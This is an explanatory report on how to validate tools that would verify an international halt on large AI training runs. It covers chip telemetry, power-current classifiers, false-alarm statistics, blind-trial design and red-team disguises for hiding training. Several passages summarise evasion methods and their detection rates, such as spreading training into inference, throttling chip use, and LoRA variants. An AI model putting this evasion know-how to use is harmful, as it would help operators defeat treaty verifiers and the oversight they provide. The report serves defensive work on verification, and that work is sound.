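# Validating AI workload verification tools without running frontier-scale training

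## What a training halt asks of verification tools

Under an international halt on large AI training runs, states would agree to stop training AI models above a set size but could continue other computing. A training run creates or changes a model by repeatedly updating its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference uses a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, without changing its weights. Both run on the same specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and often in the same data centres. A state that joined a halt and kept its data centres open would therefore have to show its rivals that its chips were not training a large model.

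Verification tools are the sensors, rules and programs that would let an outsider (the verifier) check compliance with a training halt. The operator is the company or state that owns or runs the chips.

A halt needs a definition of "large", and the usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOP) in the training run. The US government used a similar count in Executive Order 14110, which for a time required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). A common estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit formats common in training. At 40% of that peak, 100,000 A100s would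 need about three months to reach 10^26 operations. Monitoring under an agreement would have to cover clusters of thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips, which is what "treaty scale" means here.

### What the chips do in training and in inference

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers and compare the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. The backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Each chip usually processes only its own share of the batch, so the chips then exchange gradients over the interconnect, the network that links them, and average the results. Finally, the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight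 changes, updates the weights.

In large runs, each training cycle takes about a second. Thousands of chips work in sync, computing at high power and then drawing less while they exchange gradients. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a model, based on published measurements, in which computing fills 55–80% of each cycle and power falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. A meter on a building's power supply could in principle detect this regular rhythm, called the iteration cadence. The weight update also has a distinct signature on each chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of a single GPU and found the update to be the most recognisable part of training. They expect the update to be limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic speed, which would explain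 why the chip briefly draws less current.

Inference has no backward pass, gradients or weight updates. It starts with prompt processing ("prefill"), a short burst of heavy arithmetic at high power in which the model reads the whole prompt at once. The model then generates tokens one at a time ("decode"). For each new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again, so memory speed limits the rate of generation and the chip draws less power than during prefill. Serving software also adds and drops users' requests at every step. Kimpson and colleagues infer that the power of a busy inference cluster fluctuates over a broad band of frequencies, with no regular cycle.

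Training and inference also differ in memory and network use. Inference holds the weights, at two bytes each in a 16-bit format, plus some working memory for each conversation. Training holds the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per weight in a common set-up, plus intermediate results from the forward pass. One gradient exchange for a model with 100 billion weights involves about 200 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each, while a generated token takes up a few bytes.

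These are tendencies, and some permitted work doesn't follow them. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a pool of servers that only processes prompts under steady load, or a bulk evaluation job that runs overnight, may repeat synchronised bursts much as training does. A halt may also allow small training runs and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on far less data), which have the same structure as a banned run. A tool may therefore have to estimate the size of a training run as well as detect it.

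### Four families of tools

**On-chip telemetry** consists of readings that a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Nvidia's chips already supply these through standard software, tens of times a second, without slowing the job. But the operator controls the software that collects the readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent the values or replay a recording of permitted work while training runs. More ambitious designs would have the chip keep a protected log of its activity for later audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy research organisation RAND, judged that security features inside the chip would give the clearest view of what it does, but that states may have to replace insecure chips already in use.

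**External power sensors** sit outside the chip, where the operator's software cannot rewrite the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. A meter on the supply of a rack or a whole building is easier to install and guard, but it records only the sum over many chips, at perhaps ten readings a second. Such signals may reveal what kind of work is running, but they are a poor guide to how much. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide within a given power trace, for instance by using number formats that use less energy per operation. In the worst case, the trace could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in its declared format. Giving the verifier extra powers, such as the right to re-run the declared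 work, reduced that figure to 0.059 at best.

**Network limits and taps** rely on the heavy traffic between chips during training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and links out of it that are fast enough for inference tokens but too slow for gradients. They thought this would likely require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. A tap is a device, approved by both sides, that intercepts the data passing between chips so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) attempts to cover all data entering and leaving a cluster without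 a processor that both sides trust.

**Recomputation** checks the operator's own log of what its chips did. The verifier picks a sample of the log, reruns it on other hardware and compares the results. Each confirmed job accounts for some chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), and the aim is to show that too few remain unexplained for a banned run. The reruns require a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the models and data, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order". Reproducing a logged job also gives no evidence about jobs missing from the log. Baker and colleagues therefore pair recomputation with power sensors, which would estimate the total that the logged jobs must add up to.

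States could also use inspectors, interviews and whistleblower programmes alongside these measures. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, but are uncertain how effective they would be.

### Who proposed them, and how ready they are

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early detailed scheme that combined logging on the chip with later checks of the declared training. In a later, longer survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, Scher and Thiergart assumed that the cheaters would be well-resourced states. They concluded that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. In another long survey, Baker and colleagues expected operators to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based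 tools until research and infrastructure had advanced substantially.

In the Oxford survey *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that operators can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

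Since then the work has moved from surveys to experiments. In May 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety ran a workshop attended by more than 100 researchers and engineers, on subjects including recomputation and analogue sensors (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In September, Gargiulo and Kulp reported distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on one GPU. In November, Kimpson tested a check that needs no examples of training, also on one GPU (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). The method for facility meters has so far run only on simulated power traces. Its developers plan to test it on real multi-GPU training but do not yet have the equipment.

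Other parts are further behind. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant telemetry that would make a chip's own readings trustworthy does not exist yet. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its earlier survey still describes indirect methods, such as power and bandwidth monitoring, as hard to make robust against a determined cheat. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

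### The validation problem

Before states rely on a verification tool to reopen data centres or loosen a halt, they need to know its detection rate (the share of real training it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of permitted work it wrongly flags) on treaty-scale clusters. An engineer would normally measure both by running known training and known inference on the kind of system the tool is meant for and counting the mistakes, but the large training runs this test requires are illegal under a halt.

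Smaller runs remain legal, but part of the signal does not exist at small scale. A single chip does not exchange gradients with other chips, so it lacks the low-power phase that makes the cadence stand out. Kimpson and colleagues found that on one A100 drawing about 370 watts, the cadence changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. A tool that reads a building's power meter could fail on that chip but work well on a large cluster. A tool developed on single chips could also work well on them but fail on a large cluster.

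The two error rates are not equally hard to estimate, and the difference depends on what the halt leaves running. If inference continues, every busy data centre will keep producing the kind of signal that could set off a false alarm, from real hardware at full scale and with real users. Kimpson and colleagues would have a verifier set the alarm threshold from a facility's own training-free recordings, which would be plentiful. A meter that makes one decision every five minutes makes 288 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per decision would mean nearly three false alarms a day at each site. A few weeks of ordinary operation would be enough to reveal a rate that high.

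However, inspectors or a second kind of tool would have to confirm that those recordings are free of training. Kimpson found that an operator who trains while the verifier records the permitted work can leave the check unable to detect training, and that the check's later behaviour on permitted work doesn't reveal the problem. Confirming this is demanding, but it is only necessary for a limited period at known sites.

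A verifier can sample permitted inference, but it has no comparable supply of examples for measuring how often a tool misses training. There should be no large training runs to record during the halt, and if a state is running one secretly, the verifier has no labelled record of it. Even many records of honest large runs would not be enough, because the tool has to detect training by an operator who has studied it, is trying to evade it, and may choose a method that no record covers. Evidence about detection at treaty scale therefore has to come indirectly, from small runs that the halt permits, simulations, records of runs made before the halt, loads that imitate the physical pattern of training, or a few large runs that the parties agree to exempt.

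If states respond to the halt by shutting their data centres, they also lose the record of false alarms. Nobody would then know how often a tool would accuse an innocent operator at full scale, and the decision to reopen would rest on small tests and simulation for both false alarms and missed training runs. Physical inspections may help, since Scher and Thiergart argue that they can often replace technical tools that are not ready. States could reopen a few inference sites with inspectors present and run the tools alongside them. This would produce a false-alarm record at those sites within weeks, but detection of large training runs would remain as uncertain as before.

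## Deciding what a tool must show and how to test it

Small tests, simulations and old recordings can support a claim about a tool only if the claim is precise. "The tool detects training" doesn't specify the kind or scale of training, how soon and how often the tool must detect it, or what the operator may do to avoid detection. States need to agree on these details in writing before the first test. Otherwise, each can wait for the results and then choose the interpretation of the claim that suits it.

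### Which training counts

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Kimpson and colleagues designed their facility-meter method to detect pretraining's regular cadence by searching for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. They exclude runs with a cadence outside that band and runs whose chips do not synchronise at every step, so their results provide no evidence about either kind of run.

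Fine-tuning repeats the same steps as pretraining with different timing. In the power model that Kimpson and colleagues use, a fine-tuning cycle lasts about 1.4 to 3.3 seconds, against 0.7 to 2 seconds for pretraining, and power drops much further between bursts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning, trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the other weights unchanged. Its weight update takes less time and is therefore harder to detect on a single chip. If the halt permits fine-tuning, flagging it would wrongly implicate the operator, even though the tool correctly detected training.

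In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and an update shifts the weights towards the better answers. Generating the answers is inference. It takes only about a third as many operations per token as training, but memory speed limits it, so the chips may spend most of their time generating. An operator can also run generation and training on separate groups of chips. A tool that reads the power of the generating group would correctly classify its work as inference, even though the answers feed a training run. A better clue to the training run would be the regular arrival of new weights, hundreds of gigabytes at a time for a large model, but detecting it requires a network tap.

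Training can also be spread over distant sites that exchange updates only once every few hundred steps. Each site may still show a cadence, but none has to exceed the limit on its own. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that workload classifiers lose accuracy when operators divide training among several computing providers. To detect distributed training, a tool has to recognise small runs, and the verifier has to add them up across sites. A successful test on a single large cluster does not show that either can be done.

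Some services have no sharp boundary between training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier on models that keep learning while they serve users, and on training mixed with up to 20 times as much inference. Classifiers not trained on such examples caught only about half of them. For single-chip recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp, and later Kimpson, required every example of training to contain at least one complete weight update. This rule makes scoring unambiguous but suits a treaty poorly, because a service that updates its weights once an hour would count as training for only a few seconds of each hour. A treaty could instead count all the operations that contribute to a change in the weights, including the inference that supplies the training data. No physical signal reveals that total directly, and Kimpson's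 check even flagged every window of a run that computed its updates and then discarded them.

The definition also has to specify the operator. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish a benign operator, who trains without regard to the meter, from a concealing one, who knows the detector and its threshold and reshapes the work to evade it. Rahman and Tajdari separate a cloud customer, who controls only the software on rented chips, from an owner who controls everything in the building. A tool for verifying a halt between states has to work against an owner who conceals. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that protective hardware may have to withstand attackers with the resources of a state. Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because absolute protection against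 tampering is out of reach. The test then has to establish whether the verifier would notice interference, as well as whether the tool works when left alone.

### How much, how soon and how surely

Nuclear inspectors have long had to state what they are trying to detect. In its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including an allowance for losses in manufacture.

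The deadline for detecting a diversion depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal weapon components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for material in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore check material more often if it can be converted faster. The inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component, and planners can also require a certain probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

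A halt could use the same three numbers. The quantity would be the size of the smallest banned run, say 10^26 operations. The time available depends on the chips. The cluster of 100,000 A100s would need three months for such a run, but the same number of Nvidia's newer H200s, which are about three times as fast, would need only about one. An alarm after five weeks would come well before the run ended on the A100s but after it ended on the H200s. Unlike the eight kilograms of plutonium needed for a weapon, the quantity will also become outdated, because more efficient algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ansari counts these efficiency gains among the main threats to compute-based rules.

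Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count material, but a power meter is a weak measure of computation. Kimpson and colleagues put the worst-case bound on covert compute at 1.16 times declared capacity, which on 100,000 A100s would allow 10^26 hidden operations in about 32 days. Recomputation and the verifier's other extra powers cut the bound to 0.059 times declared capacity, at which the same number of operations would take about 21 months. Both bounds are upper limits on hidden computation, and they count low-precision operations that may be of little use in training. Still, these figures suggest that a power meter alone could not meet a quantity goal, and that one combined with recomputation might.

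Detection probabilities need more care when carried over from nuclear safeguards to AI workloads. The *Safeguards Glossary* gives as an example a check of fresh fuel with a 50% probability of detecting gross defects. Repeated visits raise the overall chance of detection, because the inspector picks items at random each time and the state cannot know in advance which items are safe to divert. A tool that classifies workloads has no such randomness. If the operator finds a way of running a workload that the tool misses, the tool may keep missing it for the same reason, and thirty days of monitoring may add little to one. The verifier can restore some randomness in how it chooses which logged jobs to recompute or which sites to visit.

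### The arithmetic of errors

Kimpson and colleagues mostly use a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, which would produce 2.9 false alarms a day at one site and 288 a day across a hundred sites. Reducing this to one per site per year would require a rate of about 1 in 105,000 windows. False alarms add up even faster when a tool tests each chip separately. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. If this rate held for every 30-second window, each chip would cause 88 false alarms a day, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would cause nearly nine million.

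No verifier would act on a single window at such rates. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows. Kimpson and colleagues also apply a sequential test that accumulates evidence over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If restarted every day, this test would raise a false alarm at a site about once every three years. The agreed error rates should therefore apply to the decision that triggers a response rather than to individual windows.

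The tolerable number of false alarms depends on that response. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but proves nothing by itself. One false alarm a month may be acceptable if the operator can settle the inquiry by handing over a log, but one a year may be too many if it brings a surprise inspection. Frequent false alarms also let a cheat explain away a real alarm as another harmless one. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would set it high to protect its customers. The same software can have very different error rates depending on the threshold, so a test result holds only for the threshold used.

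If a tool misses a share p of training runs, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when n is large. After 30 trials without a miss, the tool might therefore still miss nearly 10% of runs. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% at the same confidence takes 59 trials without a miss, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. Each miss raises the number of trials needed.

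| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The number of trials needed rises steeply as the required detection rate approaches 99%, which matters during a halt because every large trial needs permission. States that accept evidence of 90% detection need half as many trials as states that insist on 95%.

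The same rule applies to false alarms, except that the trials are stretches of permitted work and cost almost nothing. To show that a site will have at most one false alarm a year, the verifier needs about three site-years without a false alarm, which takes eleven days at 100 sites. Published tests fall far short of this. Kimpson's monitor raised no alarm in 0.475 hours of token generation on the test day, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or 150 a day. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that had measured false alarms for power-based detection of training. The measurements since then come from single chips and simulations.

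### What counts as one trial

The arithmetic assumes independent trials, so a test whose trials are related can easily appear larger than it is. A day-long run yields 288 five-minute windows, but they share one model, one set of chips, one network layout and one cadence, so the tool will probably either recognise most of them or miss most of them. Kimpson and colleagues say the windows in their simulated day-long runs are "not independent draws". Under one method of hiding, their detector flagged almost every window of runs with a slow cadence but only 8–20% of the windows of runs with a fast one. A tester who used only a slow run would have recorded hundreds of successes without learning how the detector performs on fast runs.

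Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each run has m windows, and any two windows from the same run have a correlation of ρ, then n windows carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. A single run with 288 windows has an effective sample size of about two if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.1.

Whether recordings count as independent also depends on the claim. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten runs of each workload on each of 17 models, and reloaded the model before every run so that leftovers from one run could not affect the next. This guards against results that reflect one unusual start-up. For a claim about models in general, however, the sample size is 17. A tool that missed none of the 17 might still miss up to 16% of other models, however many recordings the testers made of each. Rahman and Tajdari put all windows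 from a run in either the training data or the test data, so that their classifier could not score well by recognising a run from its training data.

Tests should also cover more than one day. Kimpson took four minutes of recordings from one session of token generation as the reference for permitted work. Against that reference, 29% of the same kind of work looked abnormal on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the session. A test limited to six quiet hours in one afternoon would have missed this difference.

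None of these corrections helps against an operator who chooses how to hide, because an average over ordinary workloads only estimates how often the tool would catch a randomly chosen run. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98.2% accurate on their whole collection, and its average accuracy was still 92–95% for disguises left out of its training data. But on the hardest left-out disguises, designed by attackers who had studied an earlier version, detection ranged from 43% to 87%. An operator who can rehearse in private will look for the disguise that is detected least often, so a treaty should use the lowest figure.

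Gargiulo and Kulp found the same gap when they left either the model or the disguise out of the classifier's training data. On their hardest disguise, detection was 86–100% when the classifier had been trained on the disguise but not the model, and 48–88% when it had been trained on the model but not the disguise. An extra rule raised detection to at least 98%, but they designed that rule to catch this particular disguise, so it still needs testing against others. "Tested on unseen data" can describe any of these results, so the test plan has to specify what was left out of the tool's development.

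Disguising a training run usually makes it less efficient, and a criterion can take this into account. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. States might accept a tool that misses some disguised runs if every disguise that works would double the cost of training a banned model. A fair report of the results gives both the detection rate and the added training cost for each disguise. However, fifty-nine successes against a red team's disguises put an upper bound only on the tool's failure rate against those disguises, and a larger sample would not extend that bound to disguises the red team didn't think of.

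### Designing a blind trial

Before the trial, the parties would freeze the software, the threshold and the alarm rule, and write down the number of trials, the pass mark, and how to score awkward cases such as a run interrupted by a fault. Kimpson used separate days to develop his check, set its threshold and test it. He acknowledges that he measured detection of hidden training on the development data before scoring the test day, so only part of his results comes from data he had not examined. That is normal in research, but in a treaty test the developers should never hold the test data.

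Kimpson took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and ran them on recordings of his own workloads, from the same type of chip. One flagged every window of permitted prompt processing as training. The other didn't flag prompt processing but missed one disguised training run completely. Kimpson's measuring equipment and workloads differed from theirs, so his results don't refute the original 97%, but they show how much that figure can change when someone else makes the recordings.

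Suppose, then, that 20 inference sites take part for 30 days, for a total of 600 site-days. An organiser picks 59 of them at random and hides training in the normal work on those site-days. The team running the tool submits a verdict for every site-day before the organiser reveals the schedule. If the tool flags all 59 and none of the other 541, it has shown a detection rate of at least 95% and a false-alarm rate of at most about two per site per year. This false-alarm limit is a little too low, because days at the same site resemble one another.

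If engineers visit a site only when they are about to plant training, the tool's team may guess the answer from the visitor log. To keep the trial blind, the organiser has to stage the same preparations on other days. The planted runs also have to differ in model size, network layout, kind of training and method of hiding. Otherwise the 59 trials provide evidence closer to that of a single trial. Kimpson's test had 188 scored episodes of training hidden within inference, but they came from seven runs on one GPU on one day.

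Planted runs don't have to finish, and a full day of training on 100,000 A100s uses about 10^24 operations, or 1% of a 10^26 limit. The halt may or may not permit such a run, depending on where states set the limit and whether they also restrict how many chips may train together. If they restrict the number of chips, the organiser has to plant smaller runs or loads that only imitate training, or obtain an exemption.

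After the trial, the verifier uses positive controls, occasionally running known training on monitored chips to confirm that the tool still raises an alarm. In Kimpson's experiments, a control of this kind revealed that a monitor had silently stopped working. But undisguised training is easy to detect, and a damaged tool may flag it while missing training that looks more like inference. Controls should therefore resemble permitted work as closely as a cheater's training could.

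A red team, a group assigned to defeat the tool, supplies the disguises. It should know everything about the tool, as Kimpson and colleagues assume of their concealing operator, because a state can eventually obtain the design. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of devising disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. In the last round, attackers with access to the classifier's inner workings evaded it up to 94% of the time. Retraining raised detection of those disguises to 100%, but detection was lower for unfamiliar ones, so new disguises could still work. Testing could reasonably stop when a fresh team, with an agreed budget and time, fails to push detection below the pass mark. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes first, then red-teaming by intelligence agencies or through an international competition run by the US standards institute NIST, and mass production only after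 that.

If several tools work together, the trial should record which planted runs each one missed. Two tools that each catch 90% of runs would together catch 99% if their failures were unrelated, but only 90% if the same disguise defeated both. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise expects that credible assurance will need approaches with different failure modes.

### Who runs the tests

So far, developers have mostly tested these tools themselves. The field is also small, and the single-chip power studies by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson both used equipment hosted by one company, Amodo Design. Testing this way is cheap and open and has produced public datasets, but rival states would not rely on it for their security.

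In testing a tool, a state that is party to a halt cares most about missed training when it worries that others will cheat, but about false accusations and leaked secrets when its own sites are inspected. Joint testing lets each party examine the equipment and the scoring. Speakers at the AViD workshop saw a role for open-source sensor designs, which both sides could inspect to confirm that a sensor doesn't transmit more than it should.

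In joint red-teaming, however, a state that may want to cheat later has a strong incentive to withhold its best disguise, and an honest state may withhold one so that others cannot copy it. As a partial remedy, each state can attack its own copy of the tool in private. If its experts succeed, it can refuse to rely on the tool without revealing their method. But a rival with better experts may still find weaknesses that the state missed, and a state could use a claimed private success as a pretext for rejecting a tool that works.

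A standing measurement body, modelled on the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, could keep the withheld recordings, calibrate the sensors and organise the trials. It could start before any treaty by working with publicly funded clusters, whose operators know what ran on their chips and have fewer commercial secrets to protect than a frontier company. Swiss institutions, for example, trained the open model Apertus on Alps, a public cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Records from such sites would be larger than a university laboratory can produce and better labelled than anything companies are likely to release. But the operators who volunteer would be the ones nobody suspects of cheating, so their data would help more with measurement standards and false alarms than with detecting a determined cheat.

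A body that can compel operators to cooperate is much further off. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools for possible counterparts in AI, and rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because they need a central authority that does not exist. Blind trials at commercial sites would face the same obstacle, since someone has to be able to plant workloads in an operator's data centre without telling its staff. Until such an authority exists, trials depend on agreements with individual operators.

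### When to test again

A test result describes a particular tool on particular hardware, and both change. O'Gara and colleagues warn that verification mechanisms must handle varied chip designs and network layouts, as well as later technical change. Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, holding out each of the nine in turn. Accuracy was above 99% every time, although the nine models span four generations. It was much lower when the classifier was trained on only one GPU model, and often fell below 50% when that model was a consumer card and the test was on a data-centre chip. The 99% result also covers only undisguised workloads on chips from a single manufacturer, so each new generation still needs its own trials with disguised workloads.

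Changes outside the chip can impair detection just as much. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, detection fell from 94% to 32% when the meter averaged its readings over a full second instead of half a second. A meter supplier's routine change of settings could therefore disable the tool. Data centres may also install batteries to protect the electricity grid from rapid swings in large computing loads. A big enough battery between the chips and the meter would flatten the cadence, even if nobody meant to deceive. The verifier would then have to move the meter to the chips' side of the battery or add a second meter there.

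Permitted work changes too. New serving software or a new kind of model can suddenly raise the false-alarm rate, but the verifier would notice this within days during ordinary operation. New training methods are more dangerous because they can lower the detection rate without any visible effect. If developers move more of their computation into reinforcement learning or learn to train efficiently across distant sites, a tool tested on conventional pretraining will keep running without raising an alarm.

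The agreement should therefore list the changes that void a result: a new chip generation, a change to the meter or to the power supply in front of it, a published training method outside the tested definition, or a successful attack by any red team. A small change might need only a few planted runs to confirm that the result still holds, while a new kind of training would need the full number. Retesting will matter most for tools that take longest to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, the chips and training methods used in the first trials may be out of date.

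## Tests on one chip or one server

Under almost any halt, researchers could still experiment on one chip or one server and repeat the experiments for each new generation of chips. Rahman and Tajdari used 117 GPU-hours for all their recordings. At 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of an H200, that is about 4 × 10^20 operations, or four millionths of a 10^26-operation limit. Tests this small can cover many more models, chips and ways of disguising a workload than a full-scale trial could.

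### Telemetry from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings from the chip once a second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer.

Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The training runs included 421 with attempts to disguise the workload. The hardware ranged from a laptop GPU with 6 GB of memory to a server with eight B200 GPUs, each with 192 GB. The largest model trained had 70 billion weights, and the largest used for inference had 671 billion.

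To identify training, a tool has to consider how a chip's readings change over time, as well as whether they fall within the normal range for training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and looked at arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. 101 of them fell within the training range, including some image recognition and prompt processing. A rule based on that range alone would wrongly flag this work as training.

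Their software computes 166 numbers for each window (the stretch of signal on which the tool makes one decision). These numbers describe averages, variability, regular cycles and growth in memory use. A random forest, here 400 decision trees that vote, then labels the window as training or not. On 30-second windows from runs left out of its development, it was 98.2% accurate overall and caught 98.9% of the training windows. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows.

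Most of the runs in this collection were training, whereas a verifier at an inference site would expect almost none. If one window in a thousand contained training, about 97% of the flags would be false at this detection rate and the false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The high accuracy shows that the readings contain enough information to separate the two kinds of work, but it is a poor guide to how far to trust any single flag.

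The disguises from the five rounds fall into 20 families. The table compares a classifier fitted only to ordinary work with one also fitted to disguises from families other than the one being tested.

| Kind of disguise | Detection, fitted to ordinary work only | Detection, fitted to other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced or irregular use of the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Lower memory use, or imitation of other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
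| Training mixed into inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations and variants on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Training spread over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

Five of the 20 disguise families had detection rates below 90% when the development data included no examples of the family under test. The 59% detection rate was for a simple first-round disguise, so an operator could evade the classifier fairly often without inside knowledge of it. The 92–95% averages for left-out disguises weight every family equally, so adding easy families would raise the averages without improving the tool.

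Rahman and Tajdari argue that training can be detected because the backward pass needs extra energy, which an operator can spread out but cannot avoid. This helps only a verifier who knows how many tokens the chip was supposed to process, because energy use alone does not distinguish a little training from a larger amount of inference.

### Current from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp measured only the supply current of an H200, for five seconds per recording. They recorded four workloads ten times each on 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, which gave 680 recordings. The workloads were inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before one weight update. Another 250 recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip, for a total of 930 ordinary recordings. They also made 680 recordings of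 disguised training, using four disguises on every model.

The classifier used 30 measurements, none of which depends on the overall strength of the current. Most describe how the variation in current is spread over different frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four, so the 97% accuracy is for models it had not been fitted to. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

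A slower and cheaper instrument might do nearly as well. Thinning the recordings to about 38,000 samples a second reduced accuracy only to about 95%. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. Even the reduced sampling rate is much faster than that of a building's power meter.

The classifier caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the four disguises, even when its development data did not include the disguise. The fourth was a form of LoRA in which the weight update took up only a small part of the recording. Adding the other three disguises to the development data raised the detection rate for the fourth only from 30–74% to 48–88%.

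Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule for this disguise looks for the short dip in current that accompanies a weight update. They set its threshold just high enough to flag none of the permitted work in their ordinary recordings, so the rule could not add false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and counted false alarms on others, the rule did add some. A tester should always use separate recordings for setting the threshold and counting false alarms.

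Disguising training cut its speed by 28–69% on the four models tested, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If a large cluster suffered the same losses, a three-month run would take four to ten months, giving the verifier one to seven more months to find it.

Disguises with more overhead were not always harder to detect. The hardest one to detect had an overhead of 34% on one model and 69% on another, while one that the classifier always caught had an overhead of 28–56%. LoRA is poorly suited to pretraining a new model, so states that mainly fear pretraining could tolerate some misses here, unless someone finds an equally good disguise for full training. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this an important subject for further work.

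They also suggest that disguise is substantially harder with the faster probe than with telemetry. The two studies do not settle this, because the probe may have faced weaker attacks. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, the attackers had studied the classifier, but Gargiulo and Kulp do not describe any comparable effort to tune their disguises.

### Keeping development and test data apart

Testers should keep all windows from a run on the same side of the split between development and test data, as both studies did. In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, a new 30-second window starts every 15 seconds, so each window shares half its readings with the next. If a tester shuffled all the windows and set aside a fifth for testing, about 96% of the test windows would overlap with at least one development window. The classifier could then score well by matching near-copies, and its score would be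 almost useless for predicting how it performs on new runs.

The same problem arises on a larger scale because two runs of the same model resemble each other, as do two chips of the same type and two versions of the same disguise. To find out how a tool performs on an unfamiliar model, chip type or family of disguises, the tester has to hold out every example of it.

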